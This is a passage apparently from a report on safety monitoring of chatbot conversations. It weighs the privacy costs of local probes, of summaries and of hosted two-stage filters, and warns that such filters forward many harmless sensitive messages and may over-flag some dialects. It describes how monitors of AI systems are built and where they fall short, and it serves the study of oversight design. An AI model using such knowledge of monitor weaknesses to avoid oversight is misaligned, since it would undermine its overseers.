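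Privacy depends more on where each model runs than on how many models there are. A probe runs on the same machine as the chatbot, so no message has to leave that machine. Producing summaries or intent statements offers the same protection only if the operator runs the language model locally. Reading the chatbot's answers exposes them in addition to the user's messages.

In the strict design above, a two-stage filter with a hosted second stage sends 5,790 messages to an outside company instead of 100,000. But 4,950 of those, or 85%, are harmless, and a filter that reacts to topic will tend to forward messages about illness, abuse, drugs or sex, which people have the most reason to keep private. A detector trained on limited data may also flag some dialects too often, so Liu and colleagues recommend testing it separately on different groups of users before deployment.
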